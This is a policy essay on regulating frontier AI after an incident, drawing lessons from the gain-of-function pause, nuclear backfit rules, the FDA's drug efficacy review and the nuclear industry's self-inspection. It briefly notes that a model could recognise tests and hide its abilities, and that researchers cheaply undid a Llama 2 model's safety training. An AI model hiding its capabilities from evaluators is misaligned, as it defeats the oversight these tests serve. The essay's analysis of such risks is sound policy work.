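The closest precedent comes from virology. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Some virologists use it to make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, hoping to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2012 two teams published experiments in which they altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread between mammals. Critics feared that such a virus could escape from a laboratory, but the US government kept funding the work until accidents happened in its own laboratories.

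In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. The next month, CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* reported that a CDC laboratory had also sent out H5N1 by mistake, and that abandoned vials in another government laboratory held live smallpox virus. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, told Congress that the incidents "should never have happened".

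The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, points out in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that none of this was related to the bird flu experiments. Officials reasoned that the same carelessness with an enhanced virus could be far worse. That was a fair inference, but a rule on enhanced viruses did nothing to prevent the next mistake with anthrax.

The U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause on 17 October. It withheld new federal money from experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily among them through the air. In an FAQ, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that it chose these viruses because they spread easily by the respiratory route and could cause pandemics. Computer modelling and most surveillance of natural strains could continue. Officials stopped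 the affected work under existing contracts but asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, first identified 18 projects that might be affected and later counted 21. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Ten of the 21 eventually received funding through case-by-case exemptions, NIH director Francis Collins told reporters (*U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, Scientific American). With nearly half the projects exempted, either the original definition was too wide or the exemptions were too generous.

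The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for expert advice and three for drafting, and hoped to finish within a year. The advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and finished their recommendations in 2016. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months. Virologists could do nothing to meet that condition themselves, because only the government could write the policy, whereas the owners of Three Mile Island's sister plants could shorten their shutdown by making repairs.

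### The 2017 framework and its critics

Under the new framework, agencies in the Department of Health and Human Services had to refer a proposal to a departmental panel if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use a pathogen enhanced in ways that made it a pandemic threat. The panel applied eight criteria, including that the science was sound, the potential benefits justified the risks, no safer method would answer the question equally well, and the laboratory could cope with an accident. The panel's advice did not bind the funding agency.

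By September 2022 the panel had reviewed three proposals in almost five years. Two concerned projects that had won grants in 2013, stopped in 2014 and received approval to continue in 2018. The number may have been low because few people wanted to do this research, or because agencies referred too little of it. GAO could not rule out the second explanation, because the department had never defined "reasonably anticipated".

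The same difficulty had arisen during the pause. In 2016 a nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance, proposed combining parts of bat coronaviruses with MERS and testing whether the results could infect animals and human cells. NIH staff and a review committee decided that the pause did not apply, according to emails obtained by an advocacy group and described in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. Officials had to predict what an experiment would produce, and reasonable people could disagree about the prediction.

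Neither side was satisfied. Some virologists had had their work on hold for three years, and several planned to resubmit their proposals as soon as the pause ended. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the framework did not require benefits to outweigh risks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called it a small step forward but saw a loophole in the criterion about safer methods. He argued that if a scientist asks whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between mammals, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal will always meet that criterion. The biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that he would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended.

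### Pathogen rules since May 2025

The government wrote a stricter policy in 2024, and universities prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". The replacement, due in early September 2025, appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

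In the meantime, NIH suspended grants under the order's broad definition, which included making a pathogen resistant to treatment. Scientists often grow drug-resistant bacteria to find out how a drug works. The Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 affected tuberculosis grants, and an NIH official flagged 172 more awards of all kinds for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations. The 2025 order named no pathogens and affected much more research than the 2014 pause, which had named three viruses and held up 21 projects.

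The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the broad approach. It bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review research that might meet this definition, normally within 90 days. If a project unexpectedly meets it, scientists must stop work at once and notify their funder within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such a project can lose federal funding for up to five years. The suspensions continue until agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists.

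ASM (2026) complained that the definitions would stop useful work on infectious disease. Even Lipsitch, who wants tighter controls, said the policy might be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

Nobody has settled whether the research is worth its risks. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that it can endanger the public, but not on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. An AI regulator should not expect a pause to resolve this kind of dispute, and should instead ask investigators for something they can deliver in the time available, such as a working test.

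### Applying the steps to cyber capability

The cyber benchmark that Executive Order 14409 calls for is classified. Secrecy helps because developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on tasks they have never seen. But the threshold is also secret, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part, as Reddy observes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

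The government could publish the threshold but keep the test tasks classified. De Mooy notes that export rules worked this way for decades, stating the encryption key length that triggered controls while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A published AI threshold might be "finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in current operating systems without human help". Developers could then predict during training whether a model would cross the threshold, and plan for it.

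Many developers already set their own thresholds. They publish what Zhang and colleagues call frontier safety policies, which state which dangerous abilities a company will test for, what level will trigger action and which safeguards it will then add. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, had two levels for cyber capability. A model reached "High" if it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI then had to have safeguards in place before release. A model reached "Critical" if, for example, it could develop working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, and OpenAI then needed safeguards during development as well.

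California and New York require large developers to publish policies of this kind, and the EU's code of practice calls for at least one risk tier that no current model has reached. Such a tier is useful because it makes a company decide what it will do before it has a finished model to sell. After an incident, a regulator could adopt the best existing thresholds and save months of drafting. But it should not let each company choose its own threshold and judge whether its own models have crossed it.

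Training compute is easier to use because the developer can estimate it before training starts, without running the model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the proposed American threshold of 10²⁶. With 34 trillion tokens, it would be just over.

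But the two models would have nearly the same abilities. The threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. If developers halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations will take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after three years, and the rule will no longer cover a model that has it. De Mooy therefore recommends compute as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous abilities. A developer above the line would have to take the cyber test, and only the result would trigger restrictions. Regulators would also need a way to require tests of smaller models that perform unusually well.

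### How often the test will be wrong

Any test will clear some dangerous models and hold some harmless ones. Suppose developers submit 200 models and major updates in a year, and ten of them (5%) have the dangerous capability. If the test misses 20% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless ones, it will clear two dangerous models and hold eight, along with 19 harmless ones. About 70% of the 27 models it holds will be harmless, even though the test is right about 90% of the time.

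The regulator can lower the threshold so that fewer dangerous models get through, but more harmless ones will then exceed it. The table compares the original case with a lower threshold and with a later year in which half of all models have the ability.

| Case | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Wrongly cleared | Wrongly held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of models dangerous | 20% | 10% | 2 | 19 |
| 5% dangerous, lower threshold | 10% | 20% | 1 | 38 |
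| 50% dangerous, original threshold | 20% | 10% | 20 | 10 |

The lower threshold stops one more dangerous model but causes 19 more unnecessary holds. If each of those holds costs $100 million in delay, the change is worthwhile only if the expected damage from releasing that model exceeds $1.9 billion. In the last case, ten times as many dangerous models pass the test because there are ten times as many of them, even though the test is no worse than before. So a threshold that suits the first year of a rule may be much too lax by the third.

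A second, more thorough test of the 27 held models would reduce the number wrongly held. If it missed 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, that number would fall from 19 to about two, but on average slightly less than one more dangerous model would be released. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. A model that recognises tests and hides its ability could pass both.

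Developers will complain to the regulator about false alarms, but it may not hear about misses until someone gets hurt, so it needs to look for them. The July 2026 pathogen policy lets reviewers randomly audit up to 25% of the projects that scientists have declared outside its scope. In the first case above, a random audit of 43 of the 173 cleared models would have about a 44% chance of including at least one of the two dangerous ones.

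### Several dangers in one model

A frontier model that passes the cyber test may still be able to help someone grow a pathogen. Regulators can respond by adding tests, and the EU code already covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But each added test can also raise the chance that a harmless model fails at least one. With four independent tests, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, that chance is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

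A developer cannot easily remove the ability to attack software from a model that is good at writing it, whereas virologists can drop one experiment and carry on with the rest of their work. Where possible, the duties should therefore apply to access to the dangerous capability. A developer could block dangerous requests from the public and offer the full capability to vetted security teams, without withdrawing the whole model. Fable 5 returned to the market on roughly these terms.

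### Changes after approval

After a regulator tests a model, the developer may train it further, or a customer may connect it to new tools. The EU code addresses some of these changes by requiring the developer to evaluate the model again at "trigger points", such as a set amount of additional training or a wider group of users. Virologists have to stop and notify their funder when work unexpectedly crosses the threshold, and a similar duty for AI would cover unplanned changes.

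Retesting works poorly for open-weight models, since anyone can retrain them after release without reporting it. Testers could retrain such a model before release to see what a determined user might get from it. The administration's framework avoids the problem by excluding open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Some of the most capable open models are Chinese, and their developers would have little reason to volunteer for an American test. But a rule that excludes them will restrain American developers without keeping the dangerous capability from attackers.

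A harder problem, which De Mooy raises, is that agents that work together and share tools may be able to do things that none could do alone. A test of a single model would not reveal this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together in this way. The regulator would have to test models in the groups and with the tools that developers use.

### Rules that fit only the last accident

The pathogen rules support the objection that regulators prepare for the accident they have just seen. The 2017 framework covered pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Covid killed a small share of the people it infected but did enormous damage because it spread so widely. In 2022, government advisers proposed extending reviews to pathogens with lower fatality rates (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). Gillum and Vogel (2022) complained that every few years a risky experiment made headlines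 and the government scrambled to respond, without trying to learn systematically from earlier cases.

A broader definition would cover more dangerous abilities, but it could also halt useful research, as the suspended tuberculosis grants suggest. It would be better to keep restrictions narrow and reporting duties broad. Developers would report any dangerous ability they found, but only listed abilities would trigger limits on release. The agency could add an ability to the list within days of a near miss, and the addition would lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the agency published evidence for keeping it.

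The pathogen policy requires a review at least every four years, which is far too slow for AI, where a rule probably needs one every six months. Reviewers should be willing to remove restrictions as well as add them, because once attackers can get an ability from a freely available model, limiting it elsewhere prevents little harm and keeps it from the people who repair software. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also advises lawmakers to state a rule's purpose in its text. Reviewers could then judge whether the threshold still served that purpose.

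## Imposing new requirements on models already in use

A rule for new models doesn't apply to the one that caused the incident, so a backfit, which imposes new requirements on models already in use, is often the quickest way to reduce the danger. Companies tend to resent backfits more than rules for new products because they invested based on an approval whose terms the regulator is now changing.

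Their complaint has some merit. A utility borrows billions of dollars to build a reactor, and lenders charge more if the regulator can raise the cost at any time. Engineers who alter a working plant can also introduce new faults. But if a regulator exempts everything already in service, owners have a reason to keep old equipment running. American air-pollution law in the 1970s set its strictest limits for new power stations, and many utilities kept their old coal plants running for decades.

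An AI developer has a weaker claim than a utility because it expects to sell a model for perhaps a year or two and already alters its models for its own reasons. Its customers have a better claim, since a hospital that has built its record-keeping around a model may have to retest its software after every change, even though it did nothing to cause the incident.

### The Action Plan after Three Mile Island

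The NRC's staff combined the lessons of the Kemeny Commission and the other inquiries in an Action Plan, which the agency published in May 1980 as NUREG-0660. It had well over a hundred items, many of them tasks for the agency itself, such as research. That autumn the NRC's *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements*, or NUREG-0737, set out what reactor owners had to do. It contained only the items the commissioners had approved by then, with schedules and technical explanations.

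Some of these items were cheap and responded directly to the accident. Owners had to fit an indicator showing the true position of each relief valve, which the panel at Unit 2 had lacked, and put a technical adviser on every shift. Larger jobs included reviewing the design of whole control rooms, building emergency centres, and checking whether workers could safely reach vital equipment after a core melted.

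The NRC asked owners of operating reactors to confirm within 45 days that they would meet its deadlines. Applicants for new licences had to keep to the same schedule. If an item was due before a new reactor was likely to be licensed, the owner had to complete it before getting the licence, according to the NRC's covering letter. Old and new plants therefore moved to the same standard together, so applying early gave owners no advantage.

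The work probably cost tens of millions of dollars at many reactors, and owners had to shut plants down for some of it. Utilities complained that the agency had not ranked the items by how much each would improve safety. In 1981 senior NRC managers visited a sample of utilities and concluded that the pace of new requirements might itself have become a safety problem. The agency then set up a committee to screen new requirements and, from 1983, published safety rankings. The NRC's table of Action Plan items and other safety issues includes the categories "medium" and "drop".

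That ranking was about three years too late. A plant has a limited number of engineers, and if they spend the spring on an emergency centre, they may not get to the valve indicator until summer. After an AI incident, a regulator should set a short deadline for the few repairs that address the known cause and postpone the rest until somebody has ranked them.

### The backfit rule

Utilities wanted protection against another wave of requirements. The NRC had had a brief backfit rule since 1970, and in 1985 it adopted a much more demanding one. Under the present version, officials who want to change an approved plant follow four steps:

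1. They decide whether the change is a backfit. It is one if a new rule, or a new staff interpretation of an old rule, would make the owner alter the plant, its design or the way it runs.
2. They check for exceptions. The cost test does not apply if the change brings the plant into line with its licence, existing rules or the owner's written commitments. It also does not apply if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or if the commissioners are redefining what counts as adequate.
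3. If there is no exception, they determine whether the change would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection.
4. If it would, they determine whether the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

The rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires a documented analysis for the last two steps. Officials must consider, for instance, the cost of shutting the plant to do the work and whether added complexity could make the plant less safe. If they claim an exception, they must still record the purpose of the change and their grounds for it, according to NRC guidance. In an emergency, they can issue the order first and write the justification afterwards.

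In 1993 the commissioners defined "substantial" as "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree". A change with a trivial benefit therefore fails at the third step even if it costs almost nothing. But the commissioners also allowed qualitative arguments, such as consistency with foreign practice.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, challenged the 1985 rule, and in August 1987 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the whole rule. The judges held that the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection regardless of cost, and that the rule's wording could have let officials consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The law does let them consider cost when deciding whether to go beyond that minimum. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with clearer exceptions. The group sued again, arguing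 among other things that the agency had never defined "adequate protection", and lost in 1989.

Regulators therefore disregard cost when they require a plant to reach adequate protection, and cost becomes central only when they require improvements beyond it, but no numerical threshold separates the two cases. Officials who expect a measure to fail the cost test have an incentive to declare it necessary for adequate protection.

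### Filtered vents after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Operators needed to let steam and gas out of the containment structures before the pressure broke them, but they struggled to open the vents, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. The United States had 31 reactors with the same or a similar type of containment.

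On 12 March 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued three orders. Two applied to all reactors. Their owners had to prepare for a long loss of power, for example with portable pumps and generators, and fit better water-level gauges to the pools that hold used fuel. The third required owners of the 31 reactors similar to those at Fukushima to install reliable vents. The commissioners justified the power-loss and vent orders as necessary for adequate protection, so neither had to pass a cost test. They exempted the gauge order entirely from the backfit rule, which governs new requirements for existing reactors.

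Those vents were meant to prevent a core from melting. If it melted anyway, opening the vent would release radioactive material, most of which a filter could catch. The NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, a November 2012 staff paper, compared two further changes: a stronger vent that would still work after the core had melted, and the same vent with a filter.

The staff calculated the benefit to public health as

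*D* × *V* × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) ÷ *r*

where *D* is the yearly reduction in the expected dose of radiation, *V* is the money value of each unit avoided, *r* is the discount rate and *T* is the reactor's remaining life in years. The unit is the person-rem, which adds up the doses of everyone exposed. For the filter, *D* was 8.2 person-rem, *V* was $2,000, *r* was 3% and *T* was 25 years. At that discount rate, 25 years of benefits are worth about 17.6 times one year's, so the result is 8.2 × $2,000 × 17.6, or about $290,000 per reactor. The staff used similar methods for the other benefits.

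| Per reactor | Stronger vent | Stronger vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Workers' health | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Property outside the plant | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Property at the plant | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| **Total benefit** | **$0.78 million** | **$1.34 million** |
| **Total cost** | **$2.03 million** | **$16.13 million** |

On these figures, the filtered vent would cost 12 times as much as it saved. The filter alone looks even worse, since adding it to the stronger vent would cost another $14.1 million and bring $0.56 million of benefit.

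The result depends heavily on how often accidents happen. The staff assumed one severe accident per 50,000 years of reactor operation. If accidents were ten times as common, the stronger vent would easily pay for itself, but the filtered vent would still fall $2.7 million short. The filtered vent would break even at about one accident per 4,200 years of operation.

The value of avoided radiation matters much less. In 1995, the NRC set it at $2,000 per person-rem by multiplying a value of $3 million per life by the estimated health risk from one person-rem. The NRC (2022) issued a new figure of $5,200 in 2014 dollars, which reflects a higher value per life. Using it would add only about $500,000 to the filtered vent's benefits. The value would have to be about $98,000 to close the gap on its own.

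Assuming greater damage could change the result. The staff also ran a pessimistic simulation in which the plant's own water pools and sprays trapped little of the radioactive material. Damage outside the plant came to $33 billion, and the total benefits of a filtered vent were about $14.9 million, still less than its cost. With the later dose value, the benefits rise to about $19.4 million and exceed the cost. They would fall short again if a filter cost $30 million or more, as in some estimates reported by Power Magazine.

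The staff recommended filters despite the unfavourable best estimate. They cited the uncertainty of the calculations, the weakness of these containments once a core had melted, and the many foreign regulators that already required filters or planned to. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* reported that the staff also expected filters to be the quickest option to put in place.

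On 19 March 2013 the commissioners chose the stronger vents without filters and asked the staff to work on a separate filtering rule, the NRC (2013) told Congress. The NRC's *Closure of Tier 3 Recommendations 5.2 and 6* gives two legal bases for the resulting order. The vent's role in preventing a meltdown fell under adequate protection, while its ability to work after a meltdown counted as a cost-justified improvement, although the best estimate of the cost was more than twice the benefit.

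By June 2015 the staff had changed their minds about filters. The NRC's *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015) relied on a more detailed model in which the accidents in question were less frequent. It also showed that pumping in water from outside would prevent many containment failures even without a filter. The individual risk of a fatal cancer was already less than a tenth of the agency's safety goal, so the staff concluded that filters would not substantially increase safety. In August the commissioners ended work on the rule.

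The commissioners' decision was reasonable if the estimated accident rate was right, but simply counting past accidents gives a very different rate. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had five major core accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one in 2,900 reactor-years, often enough to justify the cost of the filtered vent. Counting Fukushima as a single event gives one in about 4,800, slightly too rare to justify it. The true rate for these plants was probably lower, because Chernobyl had a very different design and American owners had added equipment since 2011. Still, the historical rate is close to the break-even point, whereas the estimated rate fell short of it by a factor of 12.

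The NRC later turned much of the 2012 orders into a general rule. Most plants had about two years from its publication to comply, and those covered by the vent order had about three, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *NRC to Issue Final Rule for Mitigating Severe Events at U.S. Reactors*. Policy has since moved in the owners' favour. An executive order called for stringent thresholds for changes the NRC can impose on approved designs, and the agency proposed new thresholds in response in July 2026 (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026).

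### The drug efficacy review

Congress imposed a much larger backfit on medicines. From 1938, manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required proof that drugs worked. The new standard also applied to drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved since 1938 on safety alone.

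The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to first assess more than 3,400 drugs, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. The agency then reviewed the findings, published its own and let manufacturers submit evidence. If the evidence was inadequate, they could request a hearing before the agency withdrew approval. Its decisions also applied to "identical, related or similar" products, many of which had gone on sale without approval.

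By 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 of the drugs, or roughly 65%, effective for at least one use, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. More than 20 years after Congress set the new standard, about a third of the approved medicines had failed to meet it or were still waiting for a decision.

The last cases have taken far longer. The FDA issued its final decision on a group of hormone combinations on 27 May 2026, nearly 60 years after it asked manufacturers for evidence in July 1966. Five proceedings are still open, including one on amphetamines. A drug may stay on the market while its case continues, so a manufacturer with weak evidence profits from delay. The Supreme Court removed one source of delay in 1973 by allowing the FDA to refuse a hearing to a company that had no adequate studies.

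An AI regulator should reverse that default. It could give developers 60 days to show that each model still on sale meets the new standard. Any model without that evidence would then lose the dangerous capability or be available only to vetted users. The regulator could save time by reviewing similar models together, as the FDA did with drugs, and by starting with the most widely used.

### What developers can change after release

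A developer that hosts a model on its own servers has more options than a reactor's owner, and most are faster to carry out. The table lists five measures and their main gaps.

| Measure | What it can reach | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter safeguards | Dangerous requests from all users of the hosted model | New jailbreaks, and copies on other companies' servers |
| Added monitoring | Misuse spread over many requests or accounts | Customers whose contracts prevent the developer from keeping records |
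| Restricted access | Anonymous and unvetted users | Stolen accounts and dishonest vetted users |
| Retraining | The model's own behaviour, including when it works alone | Older versions that stay in service |
| Withdrawal | All use of one version on the servers in question | Other developers' models with the same ability |

Tighter safeguards and monitoring usually come first because developers can add them without altering the model. They work best against misuse. Guarding against loss of control requires a monitor that can watch the model's actions and interrupt them, because a filter on customers' requests may miss the problem.

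Retraining can address the cause more directly, but it takes longer and may create other faults. A developer can sometimes restore an earlier version instead. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it within four days. Restoring an earlier version works only if that version does not have the same flaw.

Customers often build software around one fixed version of a model so that the model's behaviour stays the same. A developer that repairs only the newest version leaves those customers with the fault. If it moves them to the newest version overnight, their software may fail in ways they have not tested for. Ordinary users can also depend on an old model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that it brought the model back for paying users within days.

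A backfit order should therefore list every version it covers and every company that hosts one, since developers also sell models through the large cloud providers. Safeguards can take effect on all versions at once. For retraining or withdrawal, a regulator could give critical services such as hospitals a few weeks to switch if they accept closer monitoring in the meantime. The June 2026 withdrawal gave customers no transition period.

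None of these measures works reliably on open-weight models. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also remove the safeguards from their own copies. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid most of the safety training in Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

A regulator can still make a dangerous open model harder to get. It can order websites within its jurisdiction to stop distributing the files, and it can forbid companies from selling access to the model or its close derivatives. Covering derivatives would resemble the way the FDA applied its decisions to similar drugs. These orders would affect law-abiding businesses and some casual misusers, but determined criminals would keep the copies they had or download others from websites abroad.

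The remaining remedy is to protect potential victims. If an open model can exploit a flaw in widely used software, the government can help people repair the software. If the model can help someone make a pathogen, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders more carefully. These defences take time and cover only known dangers, so regulators have good reason to demand more evidence of safety before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model.

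### Older models under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by then, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission added in July 2025 guidelines that developers need not retrain these models to correct past actions they cannot undo, but must disclose and justify the gaps in compliance.

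A fixed date is easy to plan for and avoids a rush of legal disputes. But two years is longer than many hosted models stay on sale, so a developer can retire one without making it meet the standard. An open-weight model remains in use as long as anyone wants it. And if an older model caused a serious incident this winter, its developer could argue that the Commission had no power to enforce duties that do not apply until August. A transition period should have an exception for models that have caused an incident or have the same defect as one that did.

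### An AI backfit worked through the test

Suppose criminals have used a hosted model to attack a payment network. The regulator wants the model's developer to add a stronger classifier that blocks requests for hacking help. The model will remain on sale for another year, and the regulator follows the steps in the NRC's rule.

The classifier is a backfit because the model's approval did not require it. If the developer had promised a working safeguard as a condition of approval and the safeguard had failed, the regulator could demand a repair under the compliance exception without considering cost. It could also skip the cost test by finding that the model fell below the minimum level of safety the law requires. In this scenario, neither exception applies.

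Next, the regulator has to decide whether the increase in safety would be substantial. NRC staff could compare the filter with a numerical safety goal, but no AI regulator has one. Suppose the law treats more than a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion incident from any one model as unacceptable, and the regulator estimates this model's chance at 2%. The classifier would stop 80% of dangerous requests, but half of the attackers it stopped would switch to another model and succeed there. It would therefore prevent 40% of the expected harm and lower the overall chance of an incident to 1.2%. That is still above the 1% goal, but the classifier would remove most of the excess, so it passes this step.

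The expected benefit over the year is 2% × 40% × $10 billion, or $80 million. The classifier costs $5 million to build and $15 million to run. It also blocks 0.05% of the model's 20 billion harmless requests, or 10 million requests. At $2 each, these interruptions cost users another $20 million. The expected benefit exceeds the total cost of $40 million by $40 million, so the backfit passes.

The next table changes one input at a time across a plausible range.

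| Input | Starting value | Range | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an incident | 2% | 0.2% to 20% | −$32 million to +$760 million |
| Loss from an incident | $10 billion | $3 billion to $30 billion | −$16 million to +$200 million |
| Stopped attackers who switch models | 50% | 90% to 10% | −$24 million to +$104 million |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.05% | 0.1% to 0.02% | +$20 million to +$52 million |
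| Cost to build and run | $20 million | $40 million to $10 million | +$20 million to +$50 million |

The chance of an incident decides the result, as it did for the vents. The classifier breaks even if that chance is 1% a year, and after a single incident, reasonable people could estimate it to be well above or below that. Developers will probably want to argue about the classifier's cost, which they know best, but no plausible cost would make this backfit fail.

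If the developer planned to retire the model within about six weeks, the classifier would not be in use long enough to justify the $5 million cost of building it. The regulator could instead restrict access until the retirement date, and it should hold the developer to that date.

Regulators should also test each part of a package separately. Suppose the developer could also retrain the model for another $40 million, and stop 90% of dangerous requests instead of 80%. The benefits of the two measures together would exceed their costs by $10 million, but retraining would add only $10 million of benefit for its $40 million. Most of the benefit would come from the classifier, just as most of the filtered vent's benefit came from the vent. The regulator should require the classifier but not the retraining, unless it has evidence that attackers are getting past the classifier.

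The developer's records contain much of the evidence about the chance of another incident, such as how many users have tried the same attack, how many got past the old safeguard, and how close they came to succeeding. The regulator should demand this information along with the developer's cost estimate, and let an outside evaluator check both.

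## Leaving the response to the companies

A regulator that orders a backfit depends on the developer for much of its evidence, and no American agency has a general power to order one for AI. A government can instead leave the repair to the companies, as the Trump administration has largely done under the White House accord of September 2026. Companies understand their own systems and can act within hours, but without outside checks they decide for themselves when they have done enough.

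Two older industries tried policing themselves after a disaster. American nuclear utilities set up an inspectorate after Three Mile Island, and most people who know it think it worked. Chemical manufacturers adopted a code of conduct after the gas leak at Bhopal in India, but the code did not detectably reduce pollution in its first decade.

### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. They probably acted quickly because they feared that a second accident would close every plant in the country. Devanney, a commentator critical of the NRC, instead credits the Price-Anderson Act, which makes the owners of all reactors share the cost of a large accident at any one of them, but the law then limited each owner's share to $5 million per reactor.

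About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who watch operators at work and compare what they see with standards the industry helped to write. INPO has 300 employees and about 60 more on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026) that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

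The team reports to the utility's chief executive in person, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grade from the public, which makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but shares it with other chief executives. INPO's president traditionally showed the grades at a closed annual conference, where the head of a badly run plant had to face executives whose own plants might close if that plant had an accident.

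If a chief executive does not respond, INPO can go to the company's board. According to a 2011 presentation at CSIS, INPO's pressure could lead to changes of leadership or even a shutdown. After some members resisted INPO in its first five years, a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

Poor grades from INPO also raise a utility's insurance premiums. Utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that they own. Because the members share one another's losses, they have reason to want strict inspections. Devanney considers it nearly impossible to insure an American plant that stays outside INPO.

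INPO cannot revoke a licence, however, and it had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, put much of the blame on the operators in its recovery plan. In January 1988, INPO told the company that the fault lay with its senior management. The president resigned within weeks and the chairman retired soon afterwards. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

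Joseph Rees tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO. INPO identified the problem earlier than the NRC and understood its cause better, but Philadelphia Electric changed its leadership only after the NRC closed the plant. Without a regulator behind it, a private inspectorate might have kept sending letters without bringing about that change.

### Whether the inspections made reactors safer

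American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and no American reactor has melted down since 1979. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Utilities profit from these improvements. INPO's Jeff Place estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

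It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. During the same years, the NRC was imposing its Action Plan and stationing inspectors at every site. Electricity markets also changed, and in 2012 the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership were associated with a 10% increase in reactors' operating performance. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no American non-members to compare with members.

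INPO and the NRC can both miss serious damage. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years while both organizations were inspecting the plant.

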